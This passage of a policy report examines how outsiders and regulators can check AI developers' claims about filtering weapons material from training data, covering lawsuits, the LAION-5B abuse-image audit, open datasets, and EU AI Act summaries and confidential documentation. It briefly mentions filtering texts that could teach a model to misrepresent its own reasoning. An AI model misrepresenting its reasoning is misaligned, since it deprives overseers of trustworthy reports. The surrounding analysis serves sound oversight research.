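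Lawsuits are another route, because plaintiffs can demand information about training data, and a court can challenge a developer's account of its data even when the public cannot. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine issues "seems rather fanciful to me".

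But copyright plaintiffs look for their own works, not for weapons material. A scientific publisher might find papers that a developer claimed to have removed, but xAI notes that courts have issued protective orders to keep training data confidential. The publisher might then be unable to tell anyone outside the case that the filtering claim was false.

Whether a leak exposes a false claim about filtering depends on luck. If a model's weights leaked, testers might get dangerous answers from the model, but this would not prove that the developer had skipped the filter. A leaked dataset would allow a direct check, but these datasets contain billions of documents, and companies guard them closely. Internal messages are easier to leak and might be more useful, for example if a manager had written that the team switched off the filter to meet a deadline.

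### Lessons from food labels

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that weaken laws on data disclosure. The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what authorities can make them disclose accurately. The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do.

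The first summaries under AB 2013 illustrate the specification gap. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad types of data, such as public data and data from partners. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on data processing. Shen and colleagues found that none of the summaries was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, two of the law's original aims. Because the law was not originally aimed at weapons, it is unsurprising that it produces little information about weapons filters.

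Their evidence for the enforcement gap comes from nutrition labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Claims about food should be easier to check than claims about training data, because an inspector can buy a can of soup and measure its vitamins, while buying access to a model gives no comparable measurement of its training data. The FDA also employs many scientists, whereas Shen and colleagues find that government agencies have few if any AI experts. California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, which could help, but the attorney general had brought no case under it when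 Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026.

Competitors sometimes sue over misleading claims when regulators don't act. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about a pomegranate drink. An AI company could in principle bring a similar suit over a rival's filtering claim, but it would have to show that the claim harmed its business, and the suit might draw attention to its own filters.

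Developers also have a reason to risk the penalties under AB 2013. An honest account of their training data could help copyright holders sue them, and Shen and colleagues argue that a company might rationally prefer the smaller penalty for disclosing too little.

They illustrate the impact gap with sesame labeling. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products reported it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it. If a law required AI developers to state whether they filter weapons material, developers might similarly run the weakest filter that let them truthfully answer yes.

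Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other specialists who can interpret them. Such disclosures could work better for weapons filters than for food, because a few governments and large companies are important customers and can ask for specifics. A government could refuse to buy a model unless the contract stated the filter's recall, how the developer measured it and which training stages the filter covered. If the developer lied, the government could sue for breach of contract under existing law.

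## The case for publishing the training data

A buyer with a good contract still has to trust the recall figure the developer reports. Some groups that build open models argue that outsiders should be able to measure recall themselves, which they can do only if the data are public. When EleutherAI released *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that companies reveal so little about their filtering that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo models so that researchers can study how the data affect the models. LAION (2024), a German non-profit that publishes image datasets, argues that openness is also safer, because anyone can inspect a public dataset and help improve it. One of LAION's datasets became the best-known test of that argument.

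### How an outsider checks an open dataset

The simplest check is to run the published filter on the published raw data and see whether it removes what the developer said it removed. The word-list version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which runs on ordinary processors, should remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The version with a classifier took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half to run on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, repeating that run would cost less than $10,000, which a university could afford.

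A rerun tests only the process claim. To test the content claim, an outsider can index every word in the data, as a search engine does, and look up phrases. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes such an index for the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss model. The researchers searched for slurs in four languages and for chemical agents listed in a book of synthesis instructions. They counted total appearances instead of the share of documents containing each term, because earlier research suggests that a model's memory of something depends on how often it appears. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index of FineWeb, a large public web dataset. But counting names is a poor way to detect weapons instructions, since the name of a nerve agent also appears in news reports and history books.

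An outsider who has copies of particular documents can search published training data for them, and can find even a single page among hundreds of millions. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply many training datasets, had captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls. The researchers searched the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the pages, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

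For everything else, specialists have to read and judge the documents. Random sampling is impractical because, in the earlier example, only about 1 in 2 million of the remaining documents is hazardous. A broad detector can instead pick out suspicious documents for specialists to label. They will miss whatever the detector misses, but they can choose a different detector from the developer's.

The *Deep Ignorance* release comes close to providing what all these checks require. The table draws on the paper, the list of files that O'Brien and colleagues published, and the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

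| What has to be public | What EleutherAI released | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter | Code, the prompts used to build the word list, and a sample of 100 terms | Repeat the filtering, or look for gaps in it |
| The data before filtering | Two datasets, of about 410 million and 89 million documents | Search them and count what the filter removes |
| The data after filtering | Withheld | Rebuild them by running the same filter |
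| The models | 18 models, many with copies saved during training | Compare models trained with and without filtering |

EleutherAI also trained models with different filter settings, and the classifier's threshold affected how much data the filter removed. It removed 4.96% of the documents in the second, more scientific batch of data at a threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% at 0.5.

### LAION-5B

LAION published its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021, with links to about 400 million images on the web and the images' captions. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) described "rigorous filtering steps" for potentially illegal images. The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The filter compared each image with a list of words such as "landscape" and "porn", and tagged the image as explicit or possibly explicit if either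 of the two best matches was a sexual term. It then dropped tagged images if the caption or the image suggested children.

Schuhmann called the filter very conservative and said it dropped many harmless images, but LAION's own check gave reason for doubt. People labelled 3,456 entries and found 12 that were explicit, of which the tags had caught only four. Only tagged images went on to the check for children. Schuhmann concluded that explicit images were too rare to be a problem. The sample was also far too small to reveal child abuse images. At the rate researchers later confirmed in LAION-5B, it had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of containing even one.

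LAION-5B followed in 2022, with 5.85 billion links. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their data might include images of child sexual abuse. It also quotes someone on the group's chat server who, when asked about illegal material in LAION-5B, replied that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

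Developers were flagging some of the images in online forums by April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, began a systematic search in September. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that an outside party had approached the group after failing to get anyone to act. Researchers may not legally go looking for such images, so Thiel's team worked with digital fingerprints and never viewed them:

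1. The team took the entries that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be explicit. It sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material, checked the matches.
3. The team searched the dataset for images similar to the matches and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. In one segment, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, about 1,954 of them still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 more, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
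4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued yet. The Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. The team compared the exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking every link in LAION-5B would have taken 37 years, so the team had to narrow the search.

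Thiel published the results on December 20 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. In the report, the team called its count "a significant undercount". About 30% of the links it checked were already dead, though the images may have been online when developers trained on them. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times higher than the team's count.

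LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, the day before the report came out. In its statement, LAION (2023) still called its filters rigorous and cited a "zero tolerance policy" for illegal content. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, not from Stanford.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION had calculated fingerprints for its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare them with the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. Thiel commended the improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

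LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said this figure refuted claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images on the lists, which don't include images that nobody has catalogued. It is also 2.2 times the number Stanford had confirmed, which is within the range Thiel had guessed. LAION accepted that even the best current filters can't guarantee a clean dataset on their own, and it urged other developers to use the lists too.

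### Why no such list exists for weapons

Stanford's check depended on public links and on lists that child-protection organisations had spent years compiling. Thiel said LAION could have removed every known image before publication if it had consulted one of these organisations.

Nobody has a comparable list of text that is useful for making weapons. Child abuse images are illegal in most countries, so some organisations have a mandate to collect and catalogue them. Much of the text useful for making weapons is legal, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether a virology paper belongs on such a list. Reworded text is also harder to recognise by its fingerprint than a resized photograph, which PhotoDNA can still match.

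The nearest equivalent is a collection of 24,453 biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter. It comes from the team behind WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and researchers can apply for access. The team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, even though the papers are only a stand-in for truly dangerous documents. A government could compile a list of truly dangerous documents and give developers only the fingerprints. This would be worth doing because it would catch exact copies of the worst documents, but a dataset that passed could still contain the same instructions in other words.

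### What outsiders have found in open web data

Without a list, outsiders mostly rely on classifiers. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They wanted to separate pages that promote or enable harm from pages that only discuss a harmful subject, such as news reports and health advice.

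| Dataset | Harmful pages | Harmful sexual content | Harmful self-harm content | Pages that only discuss harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

The filters for C4 and FineWeb removed pages with sexual or hateful keywords, but the share of harmful pages in FineWeb was still almost as high as in unfiltered Common Crawl. FineWeb had less sexual content but more content about self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting. Its quality filters may partly explain this, because they remove many shopping pages and so raise the share of everything else. FineWeb's developers could truthfully say that they filtered for harmful content, but outsiders know how little the total share changed only because the data are public.

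These percentages are rough. Mendu and colleagues tested their method on 491 pages labelled by two experts. It caught 79% of the harmful pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were harmful. But they chose those pages to include many harmful ones, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of what the method flags on the ordinary web. The study covers only English. It also has no category for mass-casualty weapons, so its figures don't show how much weapons material these datasets contain. The closest category, illegal activities, consists largely of smuggling and hacking.

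A filter can also miss harmful content because it checks only part of the data. *Into the LAION's Den*, by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared captions from LAION-400M and the 2-billion-entry English part of LAION-5B, and found that the share of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Some hateful captions remained even after strict filtering, because the filter rated only the images. Similarly, a weapons filter that checks only text could miss a diagram.

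### Objections to publication

Publishing a dataset also spreads whatever the filter missed. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford urged everyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them. But Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to stop an open dataset from spreading when no central authority hosts it.

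Defenders can reply that most of this material is on the web anyway, where an ordinary search engine finds it more easily. That is often true, but a public dataset can preserve material that has become hard to find elsewhere. The book behind the Apertus search for chemical agents was freely available online until it was recently removed from search results, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* says training datasets probably contain excerpts. A full-text index would also help an attacker as much as an inspector. LAION now asks people who want its data to state their affiliation, which discourages casual misuse but makes the data a little less public.

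The documents a filter removes are harder to publish safely. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the data they filtered out "in an abundance of caution", but anyone can recover it by running the same filter on their public raw data. That is acceptable for stand-in material, but a developer that released its raw data and filter for real weapons material would be giving out a collection of the documents it considered most dangerous.

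Thiel saw the same difficulty with LAION-5B, because a public record of the deleted links would have been a guide to the images. To hide these links, LAION deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so the 2,236 links made up only about 1 in 29,000 of the deletions. This would work less well for text. In the earlier example, about 1 in 1,050 of the removed documents was hazardous, and an attacker could use a classifier to sort through them. A developer could more safely publish only the data it kept. Outsiders could then search for what the filter missed, but they couldn't rerun the filter on the original data or confirm how much it removed.

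Copyright and privacy are bigger obstacles for most companies. Publishing the data would mean distributing other people's books and articles, and it would invite the lawsuits that developers already fear. LAION avoided distributing images by publishing only links, but nobody can inspect an image once its link is dead. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed them all, although it could confirm the problem for only some. OpenAI's sources include business partners and users, who may not agree to publication. A company could publish only its data from the open web, but this would leave out licensed scientific papers, where a weapons filter may matter most.

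Even a complete and clean public dataset doesn't show that a model was trained on nothing else, so the developer would also need some way to link the model to the dataset.

None of the leading models has public pretraining data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret, and the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models release the weights without the data. The models that outsiders can check this way, such as OLMo, Apertus and the *Deep Ignorance* models, are much less capable, so a gap in their filters would do less harm. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem as those trained on LAION-5B, to varying degrees, but couldn't check them the same way because their training data are closed.

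## The EU's public summary of training content

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to describe their training content in a public "sufficiently detailed summary" since August 2025, though they don't have to release the data itself. The rule covers anyone who puts a model with a wide range of uses on the EU market, even if the model is open source. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

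Developers choose what to disclose about filtering in their system cards and how to word it. A shared form could fix this weakness by requiring them all to answer the same questions. California's AB 2013 lists topics but doesn't prescribe a form.

### What providers must fill in

The template, dated July 24, 2025, appears with guidance in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the summary, providers must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to the later fine-tuning and alignment that shape a model's behaviour. They don't have to say which sources they used at each stage.

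| Part of the form | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Identification | Provider, model versions, any earlier model it modified, date of release in the EU |
| 1.3 Size and type | For text, images, audio and video: one of three size ranges and a general description; also the languages and the latest date of collection |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
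| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders: whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video. For other private data: names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services |
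| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated any of the training data, and which models |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description |
| 3.1 Copyright | How the provider respects opt-outs from text and data mining |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of measures to avoid or remove it |
| 3.3 Other processing | Optional |

The three size ranges for text are below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Providers report the size after filtering but not before, so readers can't work out how much a filter removed. A provider that started with 20 trillion tokens could delete almost half of them and still report the top range. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the top range no longer separates large models from small ones. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same range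 as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the broad ranges.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. Under the template's instructions, a filtered version of a dataset is not a separate dataset, so a provider that ran a strict weapons filter over Common Crawl and one that ran no such filter would both write "Common Crawl". A provider that used only part of a large dataset must describe its general approach to selecting that part. That description could mention a weapons filter, but "we selected high-quality documents" would probably be enough.

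The list of domain names is the most detailed item on the form. Providers rank the domains they scraped by the amount of content and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A larger company that scraped 10 million domains would have to name a million, and anyone could check whether a particular scientific archive or extremist forum was among them. But a small site with a few dangerous pages would rank too low to appear. The list also covers only the provider's own crawling, so it leaves out sites that reached the model only through Common Crawl.

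The form reveals least about licensed data. A provider that licensed a scientific publisher's whole archive of virology papers would disclose this only by ticking a box for licensed text.

The entry on synthetic data includes distillation, or training one model on the output of another. Filtering web pages doesn't remove hazardous knowledge that comes from another model's output, so it helps to know which model produced the text. If that model is on the market, the provider must name it and link to its summary where one exists. A reader could then follow the links back to see whether the new model was trained on text from an older one, perhaps one with a weaker filter. The form doesn't show which topics the older model's text covered.

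### The field on illegal content

Field 3.2 is the only required field about removing harmful material. In it, providers describe what they did to keep material that is illegal in the EU out of their training data. The European Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of such measures, and mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works in particular. Providers fill in one box with a "general description of measures taken". They don't have to give a threshold, an error rate or the amount removed, or reveal trade secrets or specific details of their internal practices. The field doesn't require filtering, since the Commission only calls such measures "advisable" when the data are likely to contain illegal content.

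Because the field concerns only illegal content, it leaves out most weapons-relevant science. It does cover some weapons material, because the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online includes instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances for use in a terrorist offence. But the regulation exempts material published for education or research. A journal article on how a virus spreads between mammals is therefore legal, even if it would help a capable attacker more than a terrorist group's illegal manual on nerve agents.

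A provider could thus remove every such manual, keep every such article and answer the field completely and truthfully. Another provider might have built a careful biology filter like O'Brien and colleagues', and no field would require the provider to report it. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" from field 3.2, though its example is selection that makes a model more capable, whereas a weapons filter is meant to make a model less capable in one area. The provider could describe the filter in the optional field 3.3, but the Commission meant that field for processing that affects people's rights under EU law. So if a summary doesn't mention weapons, readers can't tell whether the provider filtered for them.

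### What stays confidential, and why

Someone inspecting filters would want to know the exact mix of sources and how each provider selected and processed its data in detail, but the Commission keeps both confidential.

The Commission's first reason is the wording of the law. Article 53 requires a "summary", and Recital 107, an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the article, says it should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The Commission concludes that a list of individual works would go too far. The wording also creates a difficulty for weapons filters. The summary covers content used for training, and a provider could argue that documents it removed were never used.

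The second reason is trade secrets. The Commission requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It asks for little about licensed data because rightsholders already know from their contracts what they licensed. This makes sense for copyright, but people at risk from a weapon have no contract that tells them what was in the training data.

The Commission's stated aims are copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, research and fair competition. They largely leave out public safety, and the closest mention is a remark that academics could use the summaries to evaluate the risks and harms associated with the data.

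The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and it can demand corrections or impose fines. But the Commission says the office will not check whether a provider used specific content. The office could object if field 3.2 were empty, but it will not search the data for a synthesis route to test the answer. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. A scientific publisher could ask about its own website, but a biosecurity researcher might not qualify as a rightsholder, and providers are free to refuse.

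Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detail about a dataset's contents would help much. He argues that people also need to know how and why a developer chose its data, and that documentation tends to turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story. The reason for a weapons filter is fairly obvious, but the improvised decisions matter. If a team raised its threshold because the filter was removing too much ordinary chemistry, an inspector would want to know, but the form has no place to report the change.

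### How good the published summaries are

Since August 2, 2025, providers have had to publish a summary with each new model. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2, 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026, and for most of that first year the largest developers published no summaries.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January 2026 search for public summaries on developers' websites and in model repositories and technical reports. The search found four summaries from smaller developers and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't claim to be a public summary.

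They scored these five documents on 242 questions, such as whether the provider had named its crawler. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions had more weight. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score covers how easily people could find and understand the information. The last column of the table below gives the transparency score for part 3 of the form, which includes the field on illegal content.

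| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Part 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 98.7% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 92.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 52.0% |

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much the summary reveals about the data. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little, and the researchers left out questions that didn't apply. Bria could therefore score 100% on its data sources while revealing almost nothing about them. The researchers also worked from published documents, so a score of 100% on part 3 doesn't mean a filter removed anything.

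The low score for Phi-4 is easier to interpret. Its document should have said whether Microsoft trained on public data, but instead said that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored zero for completeness on part 3, but still got 52% for that part because it did well on clarity and consistency.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. That is true of the effort involved, but Maynard notes that the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 reported no user data, no commercial licences and no crawling of their own, so they also had less to hide. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full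 summary.

OpenAI's dates fit that explanation. The company released GPT-5.2 in 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before enforcement began.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted the summaries again that week. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reported 39 summaries and 20 models that it thought should have had one but didn't. The summaries' average grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

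The lab counted models without summaries, not providers, so it is uncertain how many providers had published nothing. It had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, so Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had apparently published none. The lab may have missed some summaries, because the EU has no central register and the lab found several, including Google's and Anthropic's, almost by accident.

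More summaries have appeared since then, and on August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has grown to 80 summaries, including one each from DeepSeek and Tencent. It also names 46 models without a summary, from 13 providers. Nine of those providers had published a summary for another model, but the lab had found none from the other four, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer and Almawave. IBM was open about its training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary is not always a sign of secrecy.

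The leading developers' models have similar grades. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. The best grades, two A+s, went to small models from the developer Pleias.

### What large providers write about removal

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers the field on illegal content in two sentences. OpenAI says it applies screening measures intended to avoid or remove illegal content. These "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". Hash-matching is the kind of fingerprint check that Thiel's team ran on LAION-5B. The words "may include" make the sentence true whether OpenAI used all four methods on this model or only one. OpenAI doesn't mention weapons in the answer, and it wrote "N/A" in the optional field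 3.3.

Elsewhere on the form, OpenAI volunteers that its text, images, audio and video were filtered for "quality and safety", but it doesn't define safety. It also says that the domains it crawled most include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Such sources are likely to contain lawful but hazardous science, so it would be useful to know which ones OpenAI used and how it filtered them. The form requires the names of the top domains, but OpenAI gives only categories. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

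Microsoft hedges similarly, according to the lab, by writing that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content. The lab objects that readers can't tell whether the company did anything for the model in question. In August, the lab found that the removal field of xAI's summary for Grok listed no relevant measures, not even for child sexual abuse material. None of the three companies' answers is specific enough for an outsider to disprove.

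The lab believes that gpt-oss also needs a public summary, but the lab's running list still shows the summary as missing. OpenAI made its clearest claim about filtering weapons-related data for this model.

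## Confidential checks by the EU AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents and access that the public does not get, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives a false answer.

Confidential checks remove most of developers' reasons for being vague. A word list that would help an attacker is fairly safe with an official who must keep it secret, and rivals learn nothing about where the data came from. If a developer writes "several data cleaning and filtering methods", the AI Office can also ask which methods, on which data and at what threshold.

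Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in its answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Because negligence is enough, the Commission could fine a provider for carelessly misreporting a filter's recall without proving that anyone lied. "Incomplete" could cover a provider that truthfully describes the filter for its first batch of data but leaves out an unfiltered second batch.

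### The Model Documentation

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the transparency and safety chapters agree to write two largely confidential documents.

In the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to write Model Documentation for each general-purpose model they put on the EU market, and to keep old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's release. The AI Office sees this document only if it asks. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The chapter exempts free and open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless they pose a systemic risk.

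The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* includes these fields on training:

| Field | Recommended length | AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | 300 words | On request | No |
| Number of data points, such as documents or tokens | A figure | On request, with more precision for the AI Office | No |
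| Data curation | 300 words | On request | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | 400 words | On request | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | 200 words | On request | No |

A provider would most naturally describe a filter under data curation, the field for a general description of how it turned raw data into training data. The form's example of filtering is the removal of advertisements. Companies that build on the model receive this field without going through a regulator, so they might learn that a weapons filter exists. But the recommended 300 words have to cover every step of data processing.

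In the field on unsuitable sources, the provider describes any methods it used to detect sources that don't suit the model's intended uses. The examples given are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider would be processing unlawfully. The list isn't exhaustive, so a provider could also describe a weapons filter. But a provider that sells its model to biologists could argue that virology papers suit the intended use, and write nothing about them.

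The AI Office gets the size of the training data to at least two significant figures, which is far more precise than the three ranges in the public summary but still too coarse to reveal a gap in the filtering. In the earlier example, the million unfiltered journal articles would raise the total from 9.9 billion documents to 9.901 billion, which still rounds to 9.9 billion. The form also has no field for the size before filtering.

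The form's suggested way to identify the documented model is a secure hash, an exact fingerprint of the model's file. The form doesn't include a hash of the dataset, so a provider could show the AI Office a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on, and the AI Office couldn't detect the switch from the form.

### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. Each signatory has to assess four named risks, including the risk that its model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It then sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, without waiting for a request.

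Filtering training data comes first in the chapter's list of example safety measures, but the data it mentions are texts that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, not texts about weapons. The preamble is more relevant to weapons because it mentions reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and it acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. None of this requires a provider to filter, because the list only gives examples.

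A provider that does use a filter as a safety measure must describe it in the Model Report, explain why it is appropriate and robust enough against attacks such as further training, and state its limitations. The limitations are the most useful part for checking a filtering claim. A provider that knows its filter misses 5% of hazardous documents would find it hard to justify leaving that figure out. However, the chapter doesn't explicitly require providers to report recall, the share of hazardous documents the filter catches, so a provider could write that "no filter is perfect" and argue that it had complied.

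How much evidence a provider must give about its filter depends on how much it relies on the filter. Signatories must test their safety measures as thoroughly as their decision to release the model requires. A provider that justifies the release mainly by monitoring users, as Anthropic seems to do for Mythos 5 based on its list of safeguards, needs to show little about its filter. A provider of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, so it would probably have to show more.

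Good evidence would also be expensive to produce. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. measured their filters' effects by training models on filtered and unfiltered data, but a provider is unlikely to repeat its largest training run to get an unfiltered model for comparison. It would more likely test the filter on smaller models and argue that the results carry over to the largest one.

The Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples are questions put to the model and its answers, not training documents. Under another part of the chapter, teams that test the model should receive "relevant training data" as appropriate. Signatories must normally also hire independent outside testers, who should have adequate information on the same terms. The Code therefore gives outside testers a basis for asking to see some of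 the data, but the provider decides how much is appropriate.

The provider should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security laws require them. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days in exchange for an interim report. The interim report has to explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable, but it can omit the section that describes the safety measures. A full account of a filter could therefore arrive three weeks after the model. That may be too late for an open-weight model, since people will have downloaded copies that nobody can take back.

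Signatories also keep more detailed descriptions of their safety measures for at least 10 years and track the key decisions behind them, so that they can give both to the AI Office on request. These records should include, for example, a decision to raise a filter's threshold because the filter was removing too much ordinary chemistry text, although the public summary has no field for it.

### Who has signed

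The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the US signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume a signatory complies with the AI Act if it follows the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them.

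Signing the transparency chapter makes only a small difference to data documentation. The EU AI Act itself requires a provider to tell companies that build on its model the type and origin of the data and the "curation methodologies". xAI's business customers are therefore entitled to this information even though xAI didn't sign the chapter.

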